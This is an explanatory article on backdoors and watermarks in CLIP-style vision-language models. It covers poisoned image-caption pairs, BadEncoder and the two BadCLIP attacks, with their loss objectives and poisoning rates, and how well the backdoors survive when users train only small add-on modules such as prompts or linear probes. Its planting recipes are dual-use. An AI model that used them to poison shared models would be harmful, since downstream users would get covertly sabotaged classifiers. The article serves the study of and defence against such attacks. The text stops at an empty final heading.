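# Backdoors and watermarks in vision-language models adapted with small trainable modules

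## What are CLIP, small-module adaptation, backdoors and backdoor watermarks?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a neural network that scores how well a piece of text describes an image. OpenAI published it in 2021, and developers have since built image classifiers, search tools and other systems on it. Many of them leave its parameters unchanged and train a small add-on for their own task, which costs less than retraining CLIP and needs only a few labelled images.

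A model of this kind can contain a backdoor, a hidden response trained into it that makes it misbehave when its input contains a secret pattern and behave normally otherwise. An attacker may plant a backdoor to do harm, or the model's owner may plant one as a watermark to recognise copies later. How long the watermark lasts and how useful it is as evidence depend on which part of the system holds it and what later users do to that part.

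### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two encoders, networks that turn an input into a vector (a list of numbers). One takes images and the other takes text, and their vectors have the same number of entries, so they can be compared directly. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step took a batch of N pairs and adjusted the encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairings and lower that of the N² − N false ones. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

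This training yields a classifier for almost any set of classes. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and passes the descriptions through the text encoder. The class whose vector lies closest in direction to the image's vector wins. For an image x and K classes with descriptions t₁ to t_K, the probability of class i is

$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\,g(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\,g(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

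where f is the image encoder, g the text encoder and τ a number called the temperature. The exponentials and the division make up the softmax, a standard function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The temperature controls how sharply the softmax separates the scores: the smaller it is, the more a slight lead counts. CLIP learns it along with everything else. Radford's team started it at 0.07 and did not let the multiplier 1/τ rise above 100. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) simply writes CLIP's score as 100 times the cosine, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.01.

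Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture of a cat has a cosine of 0.27 with "a photo of a cat", 0.25 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.18 with "a photo of a car". Dividing by the temperature of 0.01 gives scores of 27, 25 and 18. Subtracting the largest score from all three keeps the numbers small without affecting the result, and leaves 0, −2 and −9. Their exponentials are 1, 0.135 and 0.0001, which sum to about 1.135. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 88% for cat, 12% for dog and about 0.01% for car. At the starting temperature of 0.07, the same cosines would have given 49%, 37% and 14%.

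A gap of 0.02 between two cosines was enough to decide the model's answer, so a trigger or a learned prompt can change that answer by turning a vector only slightly.

### What small-module adaptation trains

Hand-written descriptions are hard to get right. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, report that adding the word "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than five percentage points on Caltech101, a set of everyday object photographs. Their method, CoOp (Context Optimization), replaces the words around the class name with vectors that need not correspond to any word. Such vectors, placed beside an encoder's ordinary input tokens, are called a soft prompt. CoOp uses 16 by default, each the same length as one of CLIP's word vectors. Training compares the classifier's output with the correct label, traces the error back through the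 frozen text encoder and adjusts only these vectors. With 16 labelled images per class, CoOp was more accurate than hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average over 11 datasets.

CoOp is less accurate than hand-written prompts on classes that were absent from the prompt's training. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, measured an average accuracy of 63.2% on such classes for CoOp, against 74.2% for CLIP with hand-written prompts. Their revised method, CoCoOp, trains a small network alongside the soft prompt. The network takes the image's vector as input and produces one further vector, which CoCoOp adds to every vector of the prompt, so the class descriptions vary with the image. Accuracy on new classes rose to 71.7%, while accuracy on the classes seen in training fell by about two points.

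Both methods work on the text side alone. MaPLe (Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) puts learned vectors into several layers of both encoders. It computes the image-side vectors from the text-side vectors with small linear layers, so training fits only the text-side vectors and those linear layers. *Self-regulating Prompts* (Khattak, Wasim and colleagues, 2023) dropped this coupling and trained separate prompts in the two encoders. Its method, PromptSRC, penalizes output vectors or scores that drift from those frozen CLIP produces without learned prompts. *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning* (2025) covers the same family of prompts for aerial and satellite images.

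Soft prompts also work without any text. In *Visual Prompt Tuning* (2022), Jia, Tang and colleagues added learned vectors to the input of an image transformer, either at its first layer only (the "shallow" version) or at every layer ("deep"), and trained them together with a linear classifier. The encoder in their main experiment was an ordinary image model with no paired text encoder. The deep version beat full retraining of the encoder on 20 of 24 tasks while adding less than 1% more parameters. Small modules are popular in good part because they require training few parameters and often lose little or no accuracy.

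An adapter is a small network with a narrow middle. It squeezes a vector down to fewer numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, expands the result to full length and combines it with the original. The older designs insert one into each layer of a transformer. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP-Adapter*, put theirs after the encoder's last layer instead. If f is the image vector and A the adapter, the classifier works with

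$$f^{*}=\alpha A(f)+(1-\alpha)f$$

where α sets how much of the new vector to mix in. The same layout is still current. *Res$^2$CLIP* (2026), a method for spotting defects and other anomalies, narrows vectors of 768 numbers to 192 and widens them again, and it starts with the last layer at zero so that the adapter has no effect until training begins to change it.

Low-rank updates, usually called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), act inside the encoder. A layer of the encoder multiplies its input by a large matrix W. LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer multiplies by W + BA. After training, the developer can merge BA into W, which leaves no separate module.

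The simplest option is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on frozen image vectors without the text encoder. It needs more data than the other options. Gao's team found that with one or two training images per class, it barely matched the accuracy of CLIP with no additional training.

For a backdoor or a watermark, the important difference between these modules is which of the two vectors in the scoring formula each one can change.

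| Module | What training changes | Image vector | Text vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | Soft prompt in the text encoder | Same as in frozen CLIP | New, but identical for every image |
| CoCoOp | Soft prompt and a small network | Same as in frozen CLIP | New, and different for each image |
| MaPLe | Text-side soft prompt and coupling layers | New | New |
| PromptSRC | Separate soft prompts in both encoders | New | New |
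| Visual prompt tuning | Soft prompt in the image encoder, linear classifier | New | None |
| CLIP-Adapter (default form) | Two layers after the image encoder | New, computed from the frozen one | Same as in frozen CLIP |
| LoRA | Thin matrices inside an encoder | New if the image encoder has them | New if the text encoder has them |
| Linear probe | Linear classifier | Same as in frozen CLIP | None |

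With CoOp, for instance, the text vectors are fixed once training ends. If adding a secret pattern to an image changes the answer, the frozen image encoder must be mapping the two versions of the image to different vectors. The prompt determines only how that difference affects the answer.

### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

The pattern that activates a backdoor is the trigger. It may be a small square patch in a corner of the picture. It may also be faint noise over the whole image, as in the attack that Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP*, train into a prompt module. (A different attack by Liang and colleagues, on the encoders, has the same name, so the two need their authors' names to tell them apart.)

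In the usual recipe of the research literature, the trainer works with two kinds of examples. Clean images keep their correct labels. Copies of some images carry the trigger, and their label is the target class, the class that the backdoor is to make the model predict. Training then minimises the sum of two losses,

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{(x,y)}L\big(F_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\sum_{x'}L\big(F_\theta(G(x')),\,t\big)$$

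where F is the whole classifier, L the loss, G the operation that adds the trigger, t the target class and θ the parameters that the trainer is able to change. The first sum keeps the model useful, and so keeps the backdoor hidden. The second builds the link from trigger to target class.

Suppose the target class in the cat example is "car". If the trigger shifts the image vector so that its cosine with "a photo of a car" rises from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other two cosines don't change, the probability of "car" increases from 0.01% to about 95%.

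This kind of backdoor is targeted, meaning that every triggered image should be classified as one chosen class, t. An untargeted backdoor only has to make the model wrong, so the second sum would push the prediction away from the correct class instead of towards t. The two may be equally useful to an attacker, but a targeted backdoor is better for recognising a model. Ordinary damage to a picture can also cause errors, but a series of unrelated pictures all classified as "car" is unlikely to be an accident.

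Three figures describe the result:

- Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. It should stay close to that of a model with no backdoor.
- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class.
- Triggered accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that still receive their correct class. Some papers call it poisoned accuracy.

ASR and triggered accuracy need not add up to 100%. Take 1,000 triggered images, none of which belongs to the target class. If the model assigns 900 to the target class, 60 to their correct class and 40 to other wrong classes, the ASR is 90% and the triggered accuracy is 6%. An untargeted backdoor has no target class and so no ASR in this sense, so its effect is measured by the fall in triggered accuracy. A defence can also lower the ASR just by moving triggered images from the target class to another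 wrong class, so only triggered accuracy shows whether the model classifies them correctly again.

The baseline for ASR is not always zero. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) tested backdoored CLIP models on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and got a target rate of 9.9% even after replacing the poisoned encoders with clean ones. That is about the rate to expect if a tenth of the test images belong to the target class, so a rate near 10% in such a setup means there is no backdoor.

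### From attack to proof of ownership

A backdoor watermark is a backdoor that a model's owner plants in order to recognise copies of the model. *SWAP* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to protect soft prompts, describes its use in two stages. In the embedding stage, the owner trains the model on clean and triggered images, as above, and keeps the trigger and target class secret. In the SWAP scheme, the owner also registers the watermark with a trusted third party. In the verification stage, a verifier sends triggered images to a suspicious model and checks whether it returns the target class, usually with a statistical test over many images to rule out a few chance matches. The verifier normally has no access to the suspicious model's parameters, because the model runs on someone else's server and returns only its predictions.

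Fingerprinting is an alternative to watermarking that embeds nothing in the model. The owner checks whether the suspect model shares a trait that the owner's model already has, such as the exact position of the boundaries between its classes. A watermark also doesn't have to be a backdoor. SWAP, for example, fixes the order of the scores of extra, made-up classes without changing the predicted class.

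The attacker and the owner thus use the same mechanism and training objective for different purposes. If a user finds that an odd pattern makes a downloaded model assign every image to one class, they cannot tell from the model alone whether the backdoor is an attack or a watermark, and a careful user would remove it in either case.

Any defence that reliably removes an attacker's backdoor is likely to remove an owner's backdoor watermark too, and a technique that makes a watermark harder to remove can also make an attack harder to remove. Yang's team list fine-tuning (further training) and pruning (deleting parameters that contribute little) among the ways a dishonest reuser may try to remove a watermark. Honest users routinely do both to fit a model to new data or make it smaller, and some do them as a precaution against backdoors. Anyone who learns the watermark's trigger can also use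 it to cause errors. Yang's team count this harmfulness as one of two basic faults of the approach. The other is the false claim, in which someone passes the ownership test on a model that was developed independently.

### The encoder or the module

The parameters θ in the training objective can belong to either of two things, and which one they belong to affects nearly every practical question about a mark.

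The mark may be in the released encoder. In this case, an upstream party trains and publishes the encoder, and other people then add their own modules. Whoever planted the mark usually does not know which classes those people will choose, how many images they will train on or which kind of module they will use. The chosen classes may not even include the target class. Both an attacker and an owner who wants to recognise models built on the encoder need the mark to still work with a module that someone else has trained.

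The mark can instead be in the small module, while the encoder is an ordinary public copy. Bai's team describe an example in which a customer buys prompt training from a malicious service. The trainer knows the classes and trains the module on the mark and the task together, so the mark does not have to survive later adaptation unless the user trains the module further. Fitting the mark into the module is difficult because a soft prompt typically has less than 0.1% as many parameters as CLIP.

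A mark's location also determines what removes it. Replacing the encoder with a fresh, trustworthy copy removes a mark in the encoder but not one in the prompt. Discarding the prompt removes only a mark in the prompt.

Xiang and colleagues used swaps of this kind to find out which parts of a model contain existing backdoors. They first tested BadEncoder, an attack that retrains CLIP's image encoder. When they combined the poisoned image encoder with a clean text encoder, 99.98% of triggered images were classified as the target class. With a clean image encoder and the poisoned model's text encoder, the rate was 9.9%, the baseline for that test set. For Bai's BadCLIP, the rate was 100% with both its malicious prompt and its trigger in place, and about 10% when either was missing.

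LoRA makes the distinction between module and encoder slightly less clear. As long as its thin matrices are kept in a separate file, a mark in them is in the module, and deleting the file removes it. Once the developer merges them into the encoder's own matrices, the mark is in the encoder, which looks like an ordinary one to the next user.

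## How is a backdoor planted in a pretrained image-text encoder?

An attacker can plant a backdoor in CLIP's encoders by adding poisoned examples to the training data or by training a finished model further. The published methods differ in how much of the training the attacker has to control. They also differ in whether they tie the trigger to the text vector of a caption, the image vector of a real picture, or both. The choice of vector matters once a user replaces CLIP's text side with a learned prompt or a linear probe.

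### Poisoned image-caption pairs

Nobody reviewed CLIP's web-scraped training pairs by hand. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to show that this lets an outsider plant a backdoor. Their attacker has no access to the model and only publishes some image-caption pairs where the developer is likely to collect them. The developer then trains as usual, with the ordinary contrastive loss. All that the attacker chooses is the poison set

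$$\mathcal{P}=\{(x_i\oplus b,\;c)\;:\;x_i\in X_{\text{sub}},\;c\in C_t\}$$

where the x_i are ordinary images, b is the trigger patch and C_t is a set of captions about the target class. If the target is "basketball", the captions are real sentences from the dataset that contain the word. A few of them mislead (one describes a hoop on the side of a house), but most are about the right thing. Contrastive training then raises the cosine between a patched picture of anything at all and a sentence about basketball.

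Training could match a poisoned image to its caption by moving either the image's vector or the caption's, but the trigger works on new images only if the image encoder changes. Carlini and Terzis therefore use many different captions, because changing the image encoder's response to one patch is simpler than moving the vectors of all those captions. Xiang and colleagues support this reasoning by reproducing the attack and swapping encoders. The poisoned image encoder with a clean text encoder gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.99%, while a clean image encoder with the poisoned text encoder gave only the baseline rate.

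The attack needs few poisoned pairs. Poisoning 300 of the 3 million pairs (0.01%) in Conceptual Captions, a public set of captioned web images, gave an attack success rate (ASR) of about 50% on zero-shot classification. The patch measured 16 by 16 pixels, about half a percent of the picture, and clean accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

### What the trigger does to the image vector

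Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, describe the result as a shortcut: the encoder maps any image with the trigger towards the target caption, whatever the image shows. A simple model of this treats the vector of a triggered image as a sum,

$$f(x\oplus b)\approx f(x)+d$$

where f(x) is the vector of the clean image and d is the component that the trigger adds. Let u_y and u_t be the text vectors of the correct class and the target class, both scaled to length 1. The target class then beats the correct one when

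$$d\cdot(u_t-u_y)\;>\;f(x)\cdot(u_y-u_t)$$

The left side is the trigger's push towards the target, and the right side is the lead that the picture's own content gives the correct class.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how a trigger can change the predicted class. Let the text vector of "dog" be (1, 0) and that of "banana" (0, 1). A photograph of a dog has the image vector (3, 1), whose cosine is 0.95 with "dog" and 0.32 with "banana". Suppose the trigger adds (0, 3) to the image vector. The vector becomes (3, 4), and the cosines become 0.6 and 0.8. The first component is still 3, but the classifier now predicts "banana", with near certainty at CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01.

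Another dog photograph, with the vector (3, −1), starts farther from "banana". The same trigger moves it to (3, 2), with cosines of 0.83 and 0.55, so the answer is still "dog". Changing the answer would take a push of more than 4, compared with more than 2 for the other photograph. An ASR near 100% therefore requires a component large enough to overcome the correct label's lead in almost every image. Adding the same component to both photographs also makes their vectors more similar, raising the cosine between them from 0.80 to 0.94.

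Carlini and Terzis measured the same effect in real models. Two unrelated clean images typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.78 for two images with the trigger. If the shared component were identical for every image and at right angles to the images' own content, it would have to be about 1.8 times as long as the content to produce this rise. Real encoders don't meet these assumptions exactly, so the figure is rough, but it is consistent with the shared component outweighing the image's content.

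These attacks therefore change the vectors themselves. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes them on this basis from attacks that only shift a classifier's decision boundaries.

CLIP may be unusually easy to steer in this way. In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) measured the cosine between an image's vectors before and after a small disturbance, such as a trigger. In the deeper layers, the cosine was much lower for CLIP than for an image model trained only on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They attribute this to CLIP's broad, noisy training data, which leads it to encode many features that a given task does not need. The comparison is inconclusive because their CLIP already had a backdoor and the ImageNet model did not.

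### Why a few hundred pairs are enough

In many laboratory studies, the experimenter further trains OpenAI's released CLIP on 500,000 image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions, of which 1,500 (0.3%) carry a trigger and a caption about bananas. According to the supplementary material to Liang's *BadCLIP* (2024), training makes 10 passes over the data in batches of 128 pairs. An average batch contains 0.38 poisoned pairs, and about two in three batches contain none. Over about 39,000 batches, the model processes 15,000 poisoned pairs, counting repeats.

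This is a small fraction of the 5 million presentations in all, but the poisoned pairs all strengthen the same link between the patch and bananas. One picture shows a plant and the next a street, and both have captions about bananas. The adjustments that would link plants or streets to bananas point in different directions and mostly cancel out, while those that link the patch to bananas add up. The clean pairs do little to undo this link because they don't contain the patch. Training on each poisoned pair also moves its image vector towards the banana caption's vector and away from those of the 127 other captions in the batch.

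If this account is right, the number of poisoned pairs should matter more than their share of the data. Carlini and Terzis found this to be true within limits. With 300 poisoned pairs, their attack worked about equally well on datasets from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it worked about equally well up to 1 million pairs but weakened at 2 and 3 million. Larger models were also easier to backdoor: a model with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. The largest dataset was less than 1% of the size of the one OpenAI used for CLIP, so it is still unknown whether a few hundred poisoned pairs would be enough at that scale.

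Carlini and Terzis contrast their 0.01% poisoning rate with an average of 1% for earlier attacks on ordinary classifiers. Part of that gap exists because the earlier attacks were "clean-label", meaning the attacker could not mislabel images, whereas in a web-scraped dataset the attacker writes the captions. The laboratory setup also makes the attack easier than in the original experiment, because it uses five times as many poisoned pairs in a dataset a sixth of the size.

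### BadEncoder: towards a reference image

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) plants a backdoor without using captions. The attacker is either the company that publishes an encoder or someone who downloads a clean one, alters it and republishes it. The attacker fully controls the image encoder's training but has no access to the data or training of the classifiers that others later build on it.

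The attacker picks a reference image r of the target class, such as a photograph of a truck from the web, and collects a set of unlabelled images x of any kind. Starting from the clean encoder f, training then looks for a backdoored encoder f′ that solves

$$\min_{f'}\;-\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\cos\big(f'(x\oplus b),f'(r)\big)-\lambda_1\cos\big(f'(r),f(r)\big)-\lambda_2\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\cos\big(f'(x),f(x)\big)$$

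The attacker trains the encoder to give every triggered image nearly the same vector as the truck image, and to keep the clean encoder's vectors for the truck image and all images without a trigger. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance these aims.

Jia, Liu and Gong removed the objective's terms one at a time, using a small encoder of their own instead of CLIP. The full objective gave an ASR of 99.7%. Without the term that holds the truck's vector in place, the ASR was 59%. Without the term for untriggered images, clean accuracy fell from 76% to 50%, and the ASR dropped to 9% because the damaged classifier no longer recognised the truck.

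Every unlabelled image appears in training both with and without the trigger, so there is no poisoned share to report. For CLIP, the attackers used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. On zero-shot classification of STL10, a set of everyday objects and animals in ten classes, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.96%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.8%. For traffic signs the ASR was 99.8%, though the classifier recognised only 30% of clean signs. The ASR of 100% on house numbers is weaker evidence that the attack worked, because the clean model already assigned 54% of the triggered images to the target class.

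The attack's weak point is the reference image. In tests on the smaller encoder, one truck photograph gave an ASR of 99.7%, but two others gave 11.6% and 0.2% because the finished classifier didn't recognise them as trucks. Using all three together gave 99.2%. The attacker therefore has to choose at least one image that the classifier will recognise correctly, before that classifier exists.

### Liang's BadCLIP: towards the text and the images

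The attacks described so far use an arbitrary pattern as the trigger, which the encoder must learn to associate with the target. In *BadCLIP*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) first look for a pattern that clean CLIP already associates with the target to some degree. They assume the attacker knows the model's parameters and controls its training, though the poisoned data could also work if a victim trained on it in the standard way.

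With both encoders frozen, the attacker adjusts the pixels of the patch b to minimise

$$-\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x_i\oplus b),\,g(c_i^{*}))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\cos(f(x_i\oplus b),\,g(c_j))/\tau\big)}$$

where the c\*ᵢ are descriptions of the target, here bananas, and the c_j are the other captions in the batch. This is CLIP's own training loss, applied to the patch instead of the parameters. A further term draws the vectors of patched images towards those of real banana photographs and away from those of the same kind of ordinary images without a patch. The optimisation uses 10,000 images that do not show the target.

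The attacker then trains the encoders on the 500,000 pairs described above, using the usual contrastive loss. The 1,500 patched images come in equal parts from the images least similar to the target, the most similar images that don't belong to it, and a random selection. Their captions are natural sentences such as "cheerful baby is eating a banana".

Liang's team optimised the patch for two reasons. The patched images already lie near the target, so the encoder's parameters need to change only slightly, which makes the backdoor harder to detect. And if the encoder represents a patched image much as it does a real banana, later training on images of real bananas with correct captions will not contradict the backdoor.

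### BadCLIP++: built to last through later training

*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) develops the same idea with more constraints. The trigger is a small pattern like a QR code, which draws little attention because QR codes are common in real photographs. The attacker keeps the original caption and inserts a phrase about the target into it. These mixed captions describe the target less clearly, so the attacker picks 1,500 pairs such that the average text vector of their mixed captions is close to that of plain descriptions of the target.

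Write vᵢ for the vector of the i-th triggered image, v̄ for the average of all of these, v̄\* for the average vector of real banana images and tᵢ\* for the text vector of a banana description. With the encoders frozen, the attacker optimises the pattern b to minimise

$$\lambda_1\operatorname*{mean}_i\lVert v_i-\bar v\rVert^2+\lambda_2\max\big(\lVert\bar v-\bar v^{*}\rVert^2-\epsilon,\,0\big)-\operatorname*{mean}_i\cos(v_i,t_i^{*})$$

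This method packs the triggered images into a tight cluster, moves the cluster's centre to within a tolerance ε of the real banana images, and turns each image vector towards the text. Liang's BadCLIP had compared individual triggered images with individual examples, so the outcome depended on which examples the attacker drew.

An attacker who controls the training, and not just some of the data, also adds two terms to the contrastive loss. The first raises the cosine similarity between each triggered image and its mixed caption. The second, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the encoder's parameters, most heavily for those that matter most to its normal performance. The team also prove that a small step of clean training does not weaken the backdoor, given certain smoothness assumptions and a cluster close enough to the real bananas. The proof covers only small steps near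 the poisoned model, so the evidence that the backdoor survives real fine-tuning comes from experiments.

### Caption, picture or both

BadCLIP++ tested these methods on one version of CLIP, using zero-shot ImageNet classification. The unmodified model had a clean accuracy of 59.7%.

| Method | Trigger tied to | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch with target captions | Text vectors of captions | 97.0% | 58.7% |
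| BadEncoder | Vector of a reference image | 89.0% | 58.6% |
| Liang's BadCLIP | Text vectors and real target images | 98.8% | 58.6% |
| BadCLIP++ | Text vectors and real target images | 99.99% | 58.9% |

For zero-shot use, an ordinary patch does nearly as well as an optimised one. Differences between laboratories can be larger than these gaps. With the same number of poisoned pairs but a different image encoder, Zhang's team measured 82.7% for the ordinary patch. The case for the two BadCLIP attacks depends on how they perform after release, when users inspect the model or train it further.

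What the trigger is tied to should matter most when the text side changes. Poisoned captions draw the vectors of triggered images towards the text vector of "banana". If a user then trains a soft prompt that moves that text vector, the image vectors stay where they were. The trigger may also fail with a linear probe, which sets its boundaries by image vectors alone. A triggered image's vector can be closer to the caption "banana" than to any other caption and still differ from the vectors of real banana images. Carlini and Terzis found models in which the trigger worked for zero-shot classification but not for a linear probe, and left the reason open.

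BadEncoder does not depend on the text vectors in this way. The new classifier gives its triggered images the same label as the reference image, which is the target class if the classifier recognises that image correctly. Liang's BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ place triggered images near many real examples of the target class. Any module that learns to recognise that class, such as bananas, has to classify those examples correctly, and is likely to put the triggered images in the same class.

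Swapping the text encoder cannot test this difference. In Xiang's experiments, Liang's BadCLIP kept an attack success rate of 99.9% when a clean text encoder replaced the poisoned one, just as the caption-based attack did. But both text encoders started from the same OpenAI weights, so the clean one probably still placed the target's text vector close to where the attacker had aimed. A soft prompt trained on new data can move that vector much farther than the swap did.

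## Does an encoder backdoor survive when only a small module is trained?

A frozen image encoder responds to the trigger the same way whatever module a user trains on top of it. But the predicted class also depends on that module, so the model may not assign triggered images to the target class. In published tests, the attack success rate (ASR) after such training ranges from nearly zero to nearly 100%, depending on the module, the task and what the attacker linked the trigger to.

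### Why clean training leaves the trigger alone

Suppose a user downloads a poisoned image encoder f and trains a module with parameters φ on clean labelled images. Training solves

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{(x,y)}L\big(h_\phi(f(x)),\,y\big)$$

where h is everything that comes after the image encoder. None of the images x contains the trigger, so the loss is the same whether or not the finished model classifies triggered images correctly. Training therefore gets no direct signal to correct them. Because f is frozen, a triggered image also has exactly the same vector after training as before.

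The module can still change the answer as a side effect. A linear probe gives class k the score w_k · v + β_k for an image vector v, where w_k and β_k are learned. If the trigger adds a component d to the image vector, as in the simple model of the previous section, a triggered image scores

$$s_k(x\oplus b)\approx\underbrace{w_k\cdot f(x)+\beta_k}_{\text{score of the clean image}}+\;w_k\cdot d$$

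The last term is a bonus or penalty for each class that is the same for every image. Its size depends on w_k, and each training step changes w_k only by a weighted sum of clean image vectors. If d resembles what distinguishes real images of the target class, that class gets a large bonus and the backdoor keeps working. Otherwise, the largest bonus may go to an unrelated class.

In an example with invented numbers, a model gives a clean photograph of a dog scores of 6 for "dog", 1 for "banana" and 2 for "umbrella". The trigger adds 1, 2 and 7, which brings the scores to 7, 3 and 9, so the model answers "umbrella". This image counts as a failure for an attacker who wanted "banana", even though the model's answer is wrong.

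### Linear probes

Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on poisoned versions of CLIP as a baseline for their repair method. They used the laboratory setup described earlier, with "banana" as the target class, and tested on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The attack they call BadNet uses a small patch, while Blended mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. Each cell below gives the ASR followed by the triggered accuracy.

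| Model | BadNet patch | Blended pattern | Liang's BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CLIP, zero-shot | – / 58.29% | – / 54.16% | – / 55.34% |
| Poisoned CLIP, zero-shot | 82.69% / 10.36% | 98.52% / 1.05% | 99.83% / 0.18% |
| Poisoned CLIP, linear probe | 3.05% / 28.02% | 5.52% / 14.94% | 99.70% / 5.64% |
| Poisoned CLIP after CleanCLIP | 23.79% / 39.66% | 0.25% / 46.12% | 89.70% / 4.25% |

The first two backdoors still do much of their damage after linear probing, although their ASR is close to zero. The probe classifies about 60% of clean images correctly, but only 28% of those with the patch and 15% of those with the blended pattern. It labels 3% of the patched images "banana" and assigns another 69% to other wrong classes. The patch itself hides little of the picture, since clean CLIP classifies 58% of the patched images correctly. ASR therefore understates how well these backdoors still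 work for an attacker who only wants errors. An owner could in principle test for the same errors as an untargeted watermark.

The scoring formula suggests an explanation. The poisoned captions drew triggered images towards the text vector of "banana", which a linear probe does not use. The image vectors still contain the component d, which raises the scores of whichever classes have probe weights that align with it. This is an inference, because Zhang's team did not report which wrong classes the images were assigned to.

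*BadCLIP++* provides some support for this. It tested linear probes trained to read house numbers, a task with no banana class. With an ordinary patch as the trigger, the classifier got 87% of triggered images wrong, compared with 41% of clean ones, and gave the same answer for 62% of triggered images. A large fixed bonus for one digit would have this effect. However, the 62% figure may be unreliable, because the paper reports 5.9% on the same measure for another attack. That is impossible with ten possible answers, since the most common one must account for at least 10%.

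Liang's BadCLIP survives the probe almost intact, which Zhang's team attribute to a trigger that matches image features as well as text. They report that 99.70% of triggered images are classified as "banana" and that accuracy on triggered images is 5.64%, but these figures cannot describe the same set of images. If 99.70% are classified as "banana", at most 0.3% can be correctly assigned to another class. Real bananas make up only about 0.1% of ImageNet's test images, so accuracy could be at most 0.4%. One of the figures must come from a different run or be a mistake, but the attack still works according to either.

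Liang's attack also survived linear probes on two larger image encoders, with ASRs of 98% and 99%. The ordinary patch did somewhat better on these encoders than in the first test, with an ASR of 7% on one and 23% on the other. On a set of pet photographs, with a dog breed as the target, its ASR was 16%. A linear probe greatly weakens ordinary patch backdoors, but not always enough for a user to ignore them.

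### More attacks and other encoders

*BadCLIP++* ran the same kind of test on 13 attacks, using a CLIP model with a different image encoder (a ResNet-50). On ImageNet, the ordinary patch's success rate fell from 97% in zero-shot use to 0.2% with a linear probe. Liang's BadCLIP fell from 99% to 76%, and BadCLIP++ from nearly 100% to 87%. CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, has no banana class, so the test counted answers in a related class instead. Liang's BadCLIP reached 48% and BadCLIP++ 87%, while no other attack reached 5%.

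BadEncoder ties its trigger to an image vector, not to text, so it should suit a linear probe, but its ASR was only 1.4% on ImageNet. The paper does not explain this. One possible cause is that the attack relies on a reference photograph, which a classifier with 1,000 classes has many more ways to misclassify.

In the same paper, every attack had an ASR between 55% and 73% on pet photographs, but these figures may not be due to the backdoors. Two of the attacks had an ASR below 3% in zero-shot use, yet reached 56% and 68% here. About two thirds of the breeds in that set are dogs. If any dog breed counted as a success, which would fit the paper's use of "dog" as a second target, a classifier that ignored the trigger would score about the same.

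The team also used the poisoned images made for the ResNet-50 to poison other models, then trained linear probes on those models. On the image encoder that Zhang's team used, the ordinary patch had an ASR of 0.05%, Liang's BadCLIP 89% and BadCLIP++ 99%. These results agree well with Zhang's. On ALBEF, FLAVA and UniCL, three image-text models built differently from CLIP, the ordinary patch still had an ASR between 31% and 51%. Simple patches may therefore fail under a linear probe partly because of how CLIP arranges its vectors.

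### Learned prompts in the image encoder

Unlike a linear probe, visual prompt tuning can change the vector the encoder produces for a triggered image. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the CLIP model poisoned with Liang's BadCLIP, using 16 clean ImageNet images per class. The attack success rate was still 98.14%, and clean accuracy rose to 64.32%, so the adaptation would look successful to the user.

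Zhang's team attribute this result to the lack of triggered images in training, because a prompt cannot learn to suppress a feature that is absent from its training data. They also found that the prompted encoder's vectors remained as easy to disturb as before, and that triggered images still formed a separate cluster regardless of their content. The ASR fell to a few per cent only after the team added a second loss that pushes the encoder's vectors away from their old values.

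The retrieval results were less clear. The team added one triggered image to a collection, searched it with ordinary captions about the target class, and counted a success when the triggered image ranked in the first ten. The success rate was 75% for the poisoned CLIP, 23% after visual prompt tuning and 13% after CleanCLIP. Most of the apparent improvement, however, comes from the cutoff at ten, because prompt tuning often moved the image out of the first ten but left it far higher than a clean model would rank it. Its average position was 9% of the way down the ranking before prompt tuning and 27% after it, compared with 96% for a clean model.

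This may also explain why the same module can leave classification almost fully exposed. In classification, the triggered image only has to be closer to "banana" than to the other class names. In the search, it is ranked against real photographs of bananas, so a small loss of similarity can move it down many places.

### What happens when the whole model is trained

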